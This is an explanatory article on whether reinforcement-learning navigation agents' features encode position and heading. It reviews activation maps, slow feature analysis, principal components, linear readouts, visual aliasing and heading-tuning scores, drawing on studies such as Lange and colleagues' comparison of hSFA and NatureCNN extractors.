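# Do an agent's learned features encode position and heading? Activation maps, principal components and linear readouts

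## What it means for features to encode position and heading

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. An agent that navigates rooms or a maze usually turns each observation into a list of numbers, its features, and picks its next action from those numbers alone. Researchers often want to know whether the features encode the agent's position on the floor plan and its heading, the direction it faces. This matters in practice because an agent can hardly walk to a target behind a wall without some way of telling where it is. "Encode" can mean that the information is present in the features, that a simple formula can extract it, or that the agent's behaviour depends on it. An experiment that establishes one of these may not establish the others.

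### From observation to action

The environment gives the agent an observation, and the agent chooses an action. The environment then carries out the action and returns the next observation and a reward. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes two popular collections of navigation tasks in which this exchange can be written as a loop of a few lines of code. An episode ends when the agent reaches its goal or runs out of steps.

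An agent processes an observation in two steps, which are described in *Policy Networks*, a manual page for the widely used software library Stable Baselines3. A feature extractor converts the observation into a feature vector, and a second network maps that vector to actions. This mapping from features to actions is the policy. For images, the usual extractor is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the picture so that the same filter responds to the same pattern wherever it occurs. The library's default, NatureCNN, has three convolutional layers followed by a final layer that outputs 512 numbers.

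In *Interpretable Brain-Inspired Representations Improve RL Performance on Visual Navigation Tasks*, Lange, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) used NatureCNN as one of several feature extractors in simulated 3D rooms. Each observation is a colour image of 60 by 80 pixels, or 14,400 numbers, which NatureCNN reduces to 512 features.

This setup does not require the features to encode position. In those rooms, the agent earns a reward only when it reaches a red cube, and the reward shrinks with the number of steps taken. If reward alone trains the extractor, the features will encode position only if that helps the agent reach the cube sooner, or by accident. Extra training objectives can change that. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) also trained its foraging agents to predict their own position, and the structured spatial pattern in their internal activity disappeared when that objective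 was removed.

### Agents that receive their position and agents that must infer it

Lange and colleagues sort earlier navigation research into three groups. In the first, the researchers give the agent its true location and heading. Stable Baselines3 only flattens an input that is already a vector, so the coordinates are features from the start and there is little left to investigate. In the second, agents receive or estimate their own movements and add them up over time, which lets small errors accumulate. In the third, a network has to learn from images. Whether its features encode position and heading is a more interesting question, because the images don't contain coordinates. Turning on the spot, for example, can change nearly every pixel without changing the agent's position.

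What it means to encode position or heading also depends on the environment. MiniGrid is a flat grid of tiles, each with a symbolic code for the object on it. In its four-room task, according to *Four Rooms* by the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software, the agent receives a window of 7 by 7 tiles and a separate number from 0 to 3 for its direction. It is therefore given its heading but not its position. One standard add-on removes the direction and leaves only the window of tiles, as the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* shows. *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021) instead gives its agents the whole map, with their own cell marked and their direction written into it. A report that a MiniGrid agent's features "encode heading" therefore means very little unless the reader knows which of these inputs the agent received.

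Miniworld, the companion collection, consists of 3D rooms that the agent sees from the inside through a single camera. The agent turns and moves in small, fixed increments. Lange and colleagues set each turn to 15 degrees, so 24 turns make a full circle. But each episode starts at a random heading, so the headings across many episodes cover the circle almost continuously.

In other experiments, researchers sample a continuous room by placing the camera at evenly spaced points on a lattice and recording a view in each of several directions. A lattice of 17 by 17 points with 24 headings at each gives 6,936 images. This method gives every part of the floor equal weight, which an agent's random walk does not guarantee.

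### Room-fixed and agent-centred coordinates

Here, position and heading are measured in a frame fixed to the room. According to the Farama Foundation's *Design and Customization*, Miniworld's floor lies along two axes marked in metres by convention, angle zero points along the positive X axis, and positive angles turn left. The camera image is instead centred on the agent, showing what lies ahead of it and to the side.

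The conversion between the two needs the heading. Call the axes of the floor plan x and y, put the agent at (x, y) with heading φ, measured leftward from the x axis, and put a target at (u, v). Then:

distance ahead = (u − x) cos φ + (v − y) sin φ

distance to the left = −(u − x) sin φ + (v − y) cos φ

An agent at (2, 1) that faces along the y axis (φ = 90°) has a target at (2, 4) three metres straight ahead. After a quarter turn to the right, the same target is three metres to its left. The turn changes both of the target's agent-centred coordinates but not the agent's position. The distance to the wall ahead also depends on heading, but a feature that tracks it can look as if it encodes position, especially if the agent mostly faces one way.

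A third possibility is position relative to the starting point. The foraging study logs it alongside absolute position in a 96 by 96 arena. Since its agents start at the centre, the two differ only by a constant, and whatever predicts one predicts the other. With random starting points, the difference between them would vary.

### Present, linearly readable, used

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) is about recognising the intentions of drones from video, but its definitions also apply well here. Information about heading is *present* if the features and the heading share mutual information, that is, if knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the heading. Information can be present to different degrees. For example, a feature equal to the cosine of the heading has the same value at 60 and 300 degrees, so it can only narrow the heading down to two candidates.

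Heading is *linearly readable* if a weighted sum of the features, plus a constant, predicts it to within a chosen tolerance. Because heading is an angle, the predicted quantities are its sine and cosine. Su and Zhang define decodability relative to a family of readouts, and weighted sums are the simplest family.

An agent *uses* the heading information in its features if altering that information, with everything else held fixed, changes its actions. Turning the agent around is a weaker test because it also changes the agent's view, and almost any agent would react to that.

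A toy case shows how the three can differ. Suppose a corridor runs west to east, the agent can face only east or west, and its extractor outputs two numbers. The first is +1 in the eastern half of the corridor and −1 in the western half. The second is +1 if the nearer end wall is ahead of the agent and −1 if it is behind.

| Half of corridor | Nearer end wall | Features | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
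| East | Ahead | (+1, +1) | East |
| East | Behind | (+1, −1) | West |
| West | Ahead | (−1, +1) | West |
| West | Behind | (−1, −1) | East |

Suppose an agent's features are two numbers, each +1 or −1, whose product is +1 when the agent faces east and −1 when it faces west. The features encode heading, but not in a linearly readable way. A linear regression gives both numbers a weight of zero if the four combinations are equally common, and no weighted sum with a cut-off classifies all four correctly. If the agent's policy is to walk forward nine times in ten and otherwise turn round, whatever the features are, then the agent does not use the encoded heading either.

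Suppose the designer replaces the second number with the product of the two. A linear readout then recovers the heading perfectly, and the agent behaves exactly as before. Suppose instead that the designer keeps the original numbers and installs a policy that multiplies them and turns the agent round whenever the result is −1. The agent's behaviour then depends completely on its heading, even though no linear readout can recover the heading.

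Trained networks also show both mismatches between what can be read out and what the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested image networks that count objects by patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of the network into another. In the final layer, the parts of the network that correspond to the objects held a readable count, but patching them no longer affected the output. In the middle layers, patching flipped the output, although readouts recovered little of the count. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that readable information the network doesn't use may sometimes be left over from earlier processing.

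In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer through MiniGrid mazes written as text. They then tried to reconstruct the map, cell by cell, from the model's internal activity. On 11 by 11 grids, a small neural network got 75.7% of the cells right and a linear classifier got 39.1%. They infer from this gap that the encoding is non-linear, but conclusions of this kind depend on the set-up.

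The linear classifier received the model's activity and the coordinates of the queried cell side by side. A weighted sum cannot check whether two sets of coordinates match, so the classifier would have done badly even if the agent's own coordinates were linearly readable. Evidence that the model uses this information is also limited. Patching a single layer at the positions the classifiers read had no effect, and only patching all layers together changed the model's choice of action.

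The neuroscience argument for singling out weighted sums, made in *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), is that a single downstream neuron could perform such a readout. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) objects that later stages are often non-linear and can extract more than a weighted sum can. Whether this objection applies to a navigation agent depends on the agent's design. With NatureCNN and PPO, the training algorithm that Lange and colleagues used, Stable Baselines3 puts only a linear layer after the extractor, so each action's score is itself a weighted sum of the 512 features.

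A linear readout may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong quantity to read out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear readouts of whether a piece was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but readouts of whether it belonged to the player or the opponent reached 99%. Similarly, a linear readout of room-fixed coordinates could fail on features that encode agent-centred ones.

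### When two places look the same

Sometimes different positions or headings produce the same observation, which is called visual aliasing. If the observation is a function Ω of the agent's true state s, and Ω(s₁) = Ω(s₂), then f(Ω(s₁)) = f(Ω(s₂)) for every function f. No extractor or readout that works from one image can therefore separate the two states, regardless of its size or training time. If two identical-looking spots lie six metres apart and occur equally often, the readout with the smallest squared error predicts the point halfway between them, which is always three metres from the true position.

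One of Lange and colleagues' environments has this problem. Its two rooms have the same wall textures and can be told apart only by a distant skyscraper, which is visible from some places. The features of their main extractor were the same in both rooms. They consider such symmetries unlikely outside simple simulations, which seems too optimistic. For a test in *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026), the researchers searched real camera recordings and found a stretch where all nine of the best-matching map images came from the wrong place. Those images were similar, not identical, so a better extractor might still have separated them, which is impossible with exact aliasing.

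Memory can resolve aliasing, since an agent that remembers walking through the gap between two rooms can tell which one it is in even if the current image is ambiguous. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) traces this use of short-term memory to work by Chrisman in 1992. An agent can store recent observations, carry a summary forward in a recurrent network, or maintain a belief state, a running estimate of where it might be, as *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (2023) sets out. Adding up its own movements could also help, as *Rapid Learning of Spatial Representations for Goal-Directed Navigation* (2022) proposes for a simulated robot that confused matching quadrants of a maze. None of the agents in Lange and colleagues' comparison has a memory, so aliasing strictly limits what their features can encode.

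### The kinds of evidence

Researchers study these questions with methods ranging from inspecting single features to intervening in a running agent. Most give evidence about whether position and heading are present or linearly readable, but only interventions directly test whether the agent uses this information.

| Evidence | Question it addresses |
|---|---|
| Floor plan coloured by one feature's value | Does this feature vary with place or heading? |
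| Averaged maps and tuning scores | How strong is the pattern after pooling nearby samples? |
| Principal components | Do the directions of greatest variation in the features follow position or heading? |
| Reconstruction from sine and cosine | Can weighted sums recover the heading around the full circle? |
| Regression on coordinates | How accurately can weighted sums recover position in samples kept out of the fitting? |
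| Untrained networks and raw images | How much of that accuracy is due to training? |
| Interventions on the features | Do the agent's actions change as predicted? |

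## Colouring the floor plan with a feature's value

The most direct way to look for position in a feature is to plot the feature's value on the floor plan. The researcher lets an agent walk through the rooms and records its position, heading and feature vector at every step. The researcher then draws each step as a dot on a top view of the rooms, placed where the agent stood and coloured by the value of one feature. Each feature gets its own floor-plan map, so an extractor with 32 features yields 32 maps of the same walk.

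If the feature depends only on position, neighbouring dots have similar colours and form smooth patches. If it depends only on heading, dots of all colours are mixed together across the map, because the agent crossed each part of the floor facing different ways. To check for heading dependence, the researcher divides the headings into sectors, for example six of 60 degrees each, and draws a separate map from the samples in each sector. A pure heading feature gives each map roughly one colour, which changes from sector to sector, while a pure position feature gives the same patches in every map.

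Some features depend on both position and heading. In the corridor example above, one feature was +1 when the nearer end wall lay ahead of the agent and −1 when it lay behind. On an ordinary map, the two colours would mix along the whole corridor, and the feature would look like noise. On a map of eastward headings only, the eastern half would be all +1 and the western half all −1. A map of westward headings would show the reverse.

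Maps split by heading were in use well before the recent work on reinforcement learning. *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007) includes, for each unit in a model of a rat's visual system, one map per heading and one averaged over all headings.

### Four tasks and four extractors

Lange and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning in a February 2024 study, which they presented at a workshop on explainable AI that year. They built four Miniworld tasks, each with a red cube as the target and no other objects in the rooms.

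| Task | Agent's start | Target | Step limit | Visual cues to position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarMazeArm | Random spot in the centre room | End of the same arm every time | 1,500 | Walls cut the chequered floor at different angles |
| StarMazeRandom | Random spot in the centre room | Random | 1,500 | Same as StarMazeArm |
| WallGap | Upper room | Lower room | 300 | Identical textures in both rooms, one distant skyscraper |
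| FourColoredRooms | Random | Random | 250 | A colour for each room, a brightness for each wall |

At each step, the agent either turns 15 degrees to one side or moves forward a little. If it reaches the cube after l steps, with a limit of L, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.2 · l/L. It therefore receives at least 0.8 whenever it succeeds, so the reward itself gives it only a modest incentive to find short routes.

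The study compared four feature extractors. Two of them, hierarchical slow feature analysis (hSFA) and principal component analysis (PCA), compress each image to 32 features. Lange and colleagues fitted both before any reinforcement learning, on 80,000 images from an agent that moved at random. For these images, they removed the red cube from the rooms so that the agent could stand anywhere. Each layout needed its own hSFA extractor, and the two StarMaze tasks shared one.

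The other two extractors, NatureCNN and CustomCNN, were convolutional networks trained together with the policy, from reward alone. NatureCNN had 512 outputs. CustomCNN had the same architecture as hSFA, so any advantage of hSFA over it would have to come from the training objective. For each combination of task and extractor, the researchers trained five agents from different random seeds, for one million steps on StarMazeArm and two million on the other tasks.

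To draw the maps, they collected a fresh set of 80,000 random-walk samples in each environment. They drew no maps for CustomCNN because its agents did worse than NatureCNN's. This omission is unfortunate because CustomCNN was their control for architecture. The published maps compare hSFA with a network that differs from it in architecture, objective and training data.

### What slow feature analysis optimises

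When an agent moves, its position changes gradually, but individual pixels in its view change abruptly. Slow feature analysis (SFA) therefore searches for functions of the image whose values change as slowly as possible over time, since these may follow something stable, such as the agent's position.

Let x(t) be the image at time t and yⱼ(t) = gⱼ(x(t)) the j-th feature. Angle brackets stand for an average over time, and ẏ for the rate of change, in practice the difference between successive samples. SFA then looks for functions gⱼ that

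minimise Δ(yⱼ) = ⟨ẏⱼ²⟩

subject to

- ⟨yⱼ⟩ = 0 (zero mean)
- ⟨yⱼ²⟩ = 1 (unit variance)
- ⟨yᵢyⱼ⟩ = 0 for every i < j (no correlation with earlier features)

Schönfeld and Wiskott point out in their description of *RatLab*, a toolkit for simulating place cells, that the slowest possible signal is a constant, which carries no information. Without constraints, SFA's best solution would therefore be useless. Requiring zero mean and unit variance excludes constants. It also fixes the scale, since any signal could otherwise become slower by shrinking. The third constraint prevents SFA from returning the same signal twice and puts the features in order: the first is the slowest, the second is the slowest that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

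If an agent turns left by 15 degrees at every step, the cosine of its heading has a Δ of about 0.07, with each feature scaled to unit variance. The cosine of twice the heading has a Δ of about 0.27 because it completes two cycles per full rotation. The raw angle has the highest Δ of the three, about 0.48. It changes little on 23 of the 24 steps, but on the other it jumps from 345 degrees back to 0, and this jump dominates the average. SFA therefore selects sines and cosines over raw angles.

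SFA needs a sequence of images for training, but afterwards it computes its features from a single image, so their slowness does not come from smoothing over time. Franzius and colleagues say the belief that it does is a frequent misunderstanding.

A direct search over functions of 14,400 pixel values would be impractical, so hSFA works in layers. The first layer processes patches of 10 by 10 pixels, the second combines neighbouring patches, and the third covers the whole image and outputs the 32 features. Within each layer, a linear SFA step reduces the number of values, a second step appends their squares and products, and another linear SFA step extracts the combinations that change most slowly.

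Each SFA step has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. Lange and colleagues conclude that hSFA's outputs must be the slowest signals its architecture can extract. Strictly, this is guaranteed only for each layer given its input. Because hSFA fits its layers one after another, an early layer could discard information that would have been useful to a later one.

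Whether the slowest signals follow position or heading depends on how the agent moves. Franzius and colleagues worked this out for a rectangular room in which the animal moves at random and the features can be any smooth function of position and heading. The best features are then waves, and their slowness follows

Δ ∝ l² + (a/b)² m² + 4v² n²

Here a and b are the sides of the room, l and m count half-waves along each side, and n counts full waves around the circle of headings. The ratio v compares turning speed, in full circles, with walking speed, in lengths of side a. When v is large, any dependence on heading makes a feature change quickly, so the slowest features encode only position. When v is small, the slowest features encode only heading. Simulations with v = 32 and v = 0.08 confirmed both predictions.

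The formula also predicts what the first few maps look like. In a square room, the slowest position feature is a single half-wave that fades from red at one wall to blue at the opposite wall. Later features divide the floor into smaller and smaller patches. With v = 2, fourteen position features are slower than any feature that depends on heading, so none of the first six maps would depend on heading.

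### What the maps showed

Lange and colleagues printed maps of the first six hSFA features for each layout, coloured from deep blue (large negative values) through white (zero) to deep red (large positive values). In FourColoredRooms, the first feature was nearly constant within each room and had a different value in each of the four. In the star maze, the fifth feature was strongly positive only in the centre room. The features also distinguished the arms of the maze, even though only the floor pattern breaks the symmetry between them. As the theory predicts, early features mostly separated large regions and later ones showed local detail.

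In WallGap, visual aliasing made the maps of the two look-alike rooms identical. The same task provided the clearest example of heading. The fourth hSFA feature was a tangle of red and blue lines on the ordinary map, but splitting the same samples into six heading sectors revealed a clear pattern. The feature was negative when the agent faced south-west, positive when it faced north-east, and changed gradually in between. Heading appeared unusually early among the features here, and aliasing may be part of the reason. Whether the agent is in the upper or lower room would normally be one of the slowest signals available, but hSFA could not extract it from these images.

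PCA and NatureCNN both captured some information about location, but only a few of their dimensions showed a pattern that looked meaningful, and these were much noisier than hSFA's. In WallGap, the second PCA feature had the same kind of heading pattern as hSFA, though it was less obvious. For NatureCNN, the researchers split the fourth component by heading and saw no relation, and they also failed to reconstruct the angle by regression.

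| Extractor | Location on the maps | Heading on the WallGap maps |
|---|---|---|
| hSFA | Clear patches, from whole rooms to local detail | Clear in the fourth feature |
| PCA | Some, in few features, noisy | Visible in the second feature, less obvious |
| NatureCNN, after PCA | Some, in few components, noisy | None visible in the fourth component |

In October 2024, *Beyond Trial and Error in Reinforcement Learning*, by Lange, Engelhardt and colleagues from the same group, summarised these results more strongly, stating that PCA can extract heading but not location and that CNNs encode neither. The maps do not justify this, since the original paper reported some location information for both PCA and CNNs. Lange's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Trial and Error* (2025), gives location and heading features as an example of interpretable representations. "Interpretable" describes the evidence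 better, because a map shows how easily a person can see position in one feature. An extractor's features can together determine the position exactly even when it is hard to see in each one.

### Streaks that mean heading and streaks that don't

Lange and colleagues describe a heading feature on an ordinary map as a pile of intermingled coloured lines. The lines appear because even a random agent keeps roughly the same heading for a while. If it picks its three actions equally often, its heading typically takes about 24 steps to drift by 60 degrees, and about eight of those steps move it forward. Each stretch leaves a short line of similar colour, and later stretches cross it in other colours.

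But any feature that changes gradually along the walk leaves streaks like these, including one that tracks the distance to the wall ahead or the amount of sky in view. A very noisy heading feature, on the other hand, may look like scattered dots. Streaks on an ordinary map are therefore a reason to draw the sector maps, but they aren't enough to tell whether the feature encodes heading.

The sector maps can also hide a feature's dependence on heading. In the simulations by Franzius and colleagues with slow turning, the later heading features had several peaks around the circle. A feature that completes six cycles per full turn goes through its entire range within every 60-degree sector, so all six maps would contain every colour and look like noise, even though the feature depends only on heading. Narrower sectors would reveal the pattern, but each would contain fewer samples.

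The NatureCNN result is limited evidence because the researchers published its heading-sector maps for only one component, the fourth, in one environment. Many images in that environment leave position and heading ambiguous. This can't fully explain why the fourth component didn't show heading, because hSFA and PCA both recovered heading from the same rooms. A different NatureCNN component could have shown heading.

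### Crowded floors and empty corners

On a map with 80,000 dots, most dots are hidden under others. If the picture is 300 pixels square and each dot is three pixels wide, about six dots cover each pixel on average, and more where walls and corridors confine the agent to a smaller area. When the dots are opaque, the reader sees only the last one drawn at each spot. For a heading feature, the colour of a spot therefore reflects the direction the agent faced on its latest visit.

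Making the dots transparent helps only a little. *Gatherplot* (2023) notes that transparency can convey up to about five overlapping marks, but that blending different colours makes each one hard to identify. Blending is especially misleading on a red-white-blue scale, because a spot where the feature is strongly positive half the time and strongly negative the other half can turn pale, much like a spot where it is always near zero.

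Another remedy is to plot fewer dots. According to *Automatic Scatterplot Design Optimization for Clustering Identification* (2022), random subsampling preserves dense regions but may lose sparse ones, and low opacity makes outliers harder to find. Density plots also bring out the main pattern but often neglect sparse areas, according to *Visualization-Driven Illumination for Density Plots* (2025). *PixelatedScatter* (2025) shows a scatterplot of 581,000 forest records in which common forest types hide the rarer ones until the software rearranges the points. On a floor plan, the rare points could come from a corner the agent seldom enters or a direction it seldom faces.

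Places the agent never visited stay blank. If the page is white and the colour scale uses white for zero, these places look the same as places where the feature is close to zero, so a reader needs a separate plot of the sampled positions.

Lange and colleagues describe their sampling in two ways, so it is somewhat unclear how evenly the samples cover the floor in their maps. In the text, they report resetting at each task's step limit, which they found gave uniform coverage, but in the captions they report 80,000 steps without reset. The difference could matter in WallGap. With resets, 80,000 steps make about 267 episodes, and under the task's own rules each would begin in the upper room. None of 100 random agents reached the target in the lower room within 300 steps, so that room might have received far fewer samples. Without resets, the agent would have had more time to cross into it.

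Coverage can also change the features themselves. Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott (2025), in *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior*, computed the optimal slow features for a row of 200 places in which the agent steps left or right at random. If both directions are equally likely, the features are regular waves of even height. If the probability of stepping right drops to 48%, they become almost flat where the agent spends its time and very large where it rarely goes.

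The unit-variance constraint helps to explain this. If the agent spends a fraction μ of its time at a place, the feature's value there can be at most 1/√μ in size, so only rarely visited places can take extreme values. In the 48% example, the agent visits the far right end roughly eight million times less often than the far left. Even a small preference can therefore give a rarely visited corner the deepest colour on the map, and a strongly coloured patch may reflect where the agent went more than how well the feature distinguishes places. Schüler and colleagues suggest exploring more during data collection, or multiplying the feature's value at each place by √μ afterwards. Multiplying by √μ evens out the scale but does not fully restore the regular waves.

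This analysis assumes ideal features that can take any value at any place, with no images involved. The random walk in Lange and colleagues' study should have limited the effect, but it becomes a serious concern when the samples come from a trained agent that heads straight for its goal.

### Six maps out of 512 dimensions

NatureCNN has 512 outputs in no particular order. To choose what to display, Lange and colleagues ran PCA on them and mapped the first six components, which kept 68% to 89% of the variance, depending on the environment. Each map therefore shows a weighted sum of all 512 outputs. An output that responded in only one room could be spread across many components and not appear as a clear patch on any map.

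The selection also favours hSFA. Its first six features are the slowest of 32, and one would expect slow signals to encode position. NatureCNN's first six components are those with the most variance, which may reflect lighting, wall colour or whether the red cube is in view. Position might well be in a later component. A fairer comparison would apply one ordering to both extractors, for instance by running SFA on NatureCNN's outputs.

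How the maps look depends on the choice of axes. If hSFA's 32 features were rotated at random, each new feature would be a mixture of all the old ones. Its map would look muddled because it would overlay whole-room patches, local detail and heading streaks. But the rotated features would contain the same information, and a linear readout would recover position from them just as accurately. Position can therefore be linearly readable even when the maps look muddled.

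Even among hSFA maps, some differences are meaningless. The sign of a slow feature is arbitrary, so red and blue can be swapped. Franzius and colleagues also found that features of nearly equal slowness can mix, so in a square room, for example, the colour gradient may run diagonally instead of parallel to a wall.

The NatureCNN maps are also limited because, for each environment, they come from only the best-performing of the five agents. That agent is a sensible place to look for position features if they help performance, but networks trained from different seeds can learn different features, and one network per environment doesn't show how much the maps vary. hSFA needs repeated runs less because it has no random starting weights.

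The code repository, wiskott-lab's *SFA for Navigation*, includes the fitted hSFA and PCA extractors and the notebooks that draw the maps, so readers can map features beyond the first six. It also has a notebook for the CNN maps but lists no trained CNN agents, so mapping NatureCNN's other components may require training the agents again.

### Other studies that mapped learned features

The 2024 study tested an extractor design from 2015 in small simulated rooms, and its maps are best read as one early comparison. In *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) had already reported some evidence against a general conclusion about CNNs. They trained an agent with three convolutional layers, followed by a layer of 50 units, to find a fixed, unmarked goal in a square arena with coloured walls. They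 mapped each of the 50 units separately for six headings. Some units responded in one part of the arena regardless of heading, although the network had learned from reward alone.

These units appeared when the agent could choose moves by compass direction, such as "go north". When it could only step forward or turn left and right, it still learned the task but developed no such units. Lange and colleagues' agents also moved by stepping and turning, and their target was a visible cube that they could walk up to. NatureCNN's poor maps may therefore be due as much to the task and the actions as to the network. Field of view could also matter. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agent saw 240 degrees of its surroundings, which makes it easier to recognise a place from any direction.

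Lange carried out the study at Bochum, where work has continued, mostly on SFA itself. The Institut für Neuroinformatik's project page describes research on how well optimal slow features suit reinforcement learning, including the analysis by Schüler and colleagues. Höner's thesis, *On Feature Space Reduction and State Space Discretization*, compared SFA with CNNs in another simulated 3D environment and found that they could reach similar task performance. One version of the SFA agent was given floor coordinates as a target and navigated to them, which tests position information more strictly than a coloured map does.

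In earlier work with a physical robot, Böhmer (2012, *Robot Navigation using Reinforcement Learning and Slow Feature Analysis*) trained slow features on video from the robot's camera, and the robot then reached its goal area in about 80% of trials. The features worked only in the room where the robot had collected the video. Likewise, a clean activation map in one room doesn't show that the feature will produce a clean map in another.

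Researchers outside Bochum have since drawn similar maps for agents with memory. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) trained an agent to find an invisible reward in a 3D maze and mapped units at several stages of its network. Many of these units responded in compact regions of the maze. Plots of where the agent spent its time show that its coverage of the maze changed during training. In the later stages of training, it tended to pass through the bottom right corner on its way to the goal, wherever it had started.

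Lin and colleagues scale the colours in each unit's map from that unit's minimum to its maximum. This makes faint patterns visible, but it also makes a unit that barely changes seem to vary as much as one that changes a great deal. They reduce the risk of misreading the maps by also reporting a numerical score for spatial information.

*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) maps units of a network that learned to predict what comes next along routes through a branching maze. Some units responded across a whole group of branches, others in a single dead end or along one particular path. Similar patterns appeared in a long-trained agent and in a model trained on the movements of real mice. The researchers chose which units to display as examples of tuning that can emerge, so the maps show that such units exist but not how common they are.

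## Averaged activation maps and scores for spatial tuning

Dots on a floor-plan map hide one another. To avoid this, the researcher can make an averaged map by dividing the floor into squares, called bins, and colouring each bin by the mean activation of all samples taken there. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, used 32 by 32 bins. For heading plots, they averaged the activation within each of 20 sectors of 18 degrees. In this literature, a unit is a single element of a network layer, and its activation is one feature.

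Smoothing is an alternative to bins. Each point g on the map gets a weighted average of all samples, with more weight for nearby ones. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used

map value at g = Σ hₜ wₜ / Σ wₜ, with wₜ = exp(−dₜ²/2σ²)

Here hₜ is the unit's activation at step t, dₜ is the agent's distance from g at that step, and σ sets the width of the smoothing. For a heading plot, the distance is the angle between two headings.

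An earlier paper, *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023), prints a formula that divides the weighted sum of activations by the total number of steps instead of the sum of the weights. Suppose a unit's activation is always 1, and the agent spends 90 steps in one corner and 10 in another. Dividing by the sum of the weights correctly gives 1 in both corners. Dividing by 100 gives 0.9 and 0.1, so the difference in the map reflects only where the agent spent its time. The paper calls the result a weighted average, so the code may differ from the printed formula.

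Averaging can make a weak pattern look strong. Suppose a unit's activation averages 0.1 in one room and 0 in the other, but varies by about 1 from sample to sample. With 10,000 independent samples per room, the error in each mean is only about 0.01, so the two rooms look clearly different on the map. Yet someone who guessed the room from a single activation would be right only about 52% of the time. Smoothing also adds patterns of its own. In the 2023 paper, the smoothing width σ was 20 in an arena 300 wide, and the map's 30 by 30 points were about 10 apart. Neighbouring points were therefore averages of nearly the same samples, and even noise would have formed smooth patches.

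### Labels from neuroscience

Researchers often name units after cells that neuroscientists have recorded in the brains of rats and other mammals.

| Label | Averaged map | Heading plot |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One or a few compact patches | Flat |
| Head-direction | Flat | One peak |
| Border | A strip along a wall, sometimes along several | Flat |
| Grid | Many patches, at the corners of a lattice of equilateral triangles | Flat |

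Real units don't always fit neatly into one type. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network of 100 units to keep track of its position from its speed and direction. Some units had grid-like maps, and their tuning to heading ranged from weak to strong. Others responded along walls or in parallel bands, and most of the rest had stable maps with no regular pattern. Spatial units also appear in untrained networks, so labeling a unit as spatial doesn't show that training produced its tuning.

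A grid unit has the same activation at every corner of its lattice, so it can't distinguish those places alone, but units with different spacings can distinguish them together. Suppose one group of units in a corridor repeats every 3 metres and another every 4. At 7 metres, the agent is 1 metre into the first group's cycle and 3 metres into the second's, and no other whole-metre position between 0 and 11 gives that combination. But each unit is active in many places, so recognising one place requires detecting a particular combination of units. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, point out that a linear readout can't do this. A network's grid units could therefore encode position precisely even if a linear readout of position does badly.

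### A score for heading tuning

To compare hundreds of units, researchers reduce each heading plot to one number. Picture an arrow for each heading θₖ, pointing in that direction and as long as the unit's mean activation aₖ there. The score is the length of the summed arrows divided by the total activation:

R = √[(Σ aₖ cos θₖ)² + (Σ aₖ sin θₖ)²] / Σ aₖ

This is the mean resultant length. It is 1 if the unit responds at only one heading and 0 if it responds equally at all of them.

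Suppose a unit has activations 4, 1, 0 and 1 at headings of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The arrows at 90 and 270 degrees cancel, which leaves a sum of length 4. The total activation is 6, so R = 4/6, or about 0.67. Banino and colleagues counted a unit as tuned to heading if R was above 0.47.

If the activations are instead 3, 0, 3 and 0, the two arrows of length 3 point in opposite directions and R is zero, the same as for a unit that ignores heading. Yet this unit distinguishes 0 and 180 degrees from 90 and 270. Liu and Borisyuk found a unit in one of their water-maze agents whose activation rose and fell several times around the circle, and it got a low score for this reason. Doubling every angle before adding the arrows fixes the two-peak case, because 0 and 180 degrees then point the same way and the score is 1. Tripling the angles does the same for three evenly spaced peaks.

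The score also depends on the unit's baseline. Adding 10 to each activation in the first example leaves the differences between headings unchanged, but R drops to 4/46, or about 0.09. Subtracting 1.5 from each makes the total activation zero, so R is undefined. Neuroscientists rarely have this problem because a neuron's firing rate can't be negative, but many learned features can be. Slow features have zero mean by construction, so R is unsuitable for them.

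Liu and Borisyuk handle negative values by subtracting the unit's mean, scoring the positive and negative parts separately, and averaging the two scores. As they describe it, they take the mean of the arrows without dividing by total activation, so a unit with larger activations scores higher even if its tuning has the same shape.

### When the agent's habits mix position with heading

An agent's own behaviour can make a heading unit look like a place unit. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 when the agent faces east and 0 otherwise, and the agent faces east only in the left of two rooms:

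| | Facing east | Facing west |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | 50 samples | 50 samples |
| Right room | 0 samples | 100 samples |

The unit's averaged map is 0.5 throughout the left room and 0 throughout the right, just like the map of a place unit for the left room. A true place unit can just as easily appear tuned to heading. If its activation is 1 in the left room and 0 in the right, it averages 1 over the eastward samples and 0.33 over the westward ones. Its heading score is then (1 − 0.33)/(1 + 0.33) = 0.5, although its activation doesn't depend on heading.

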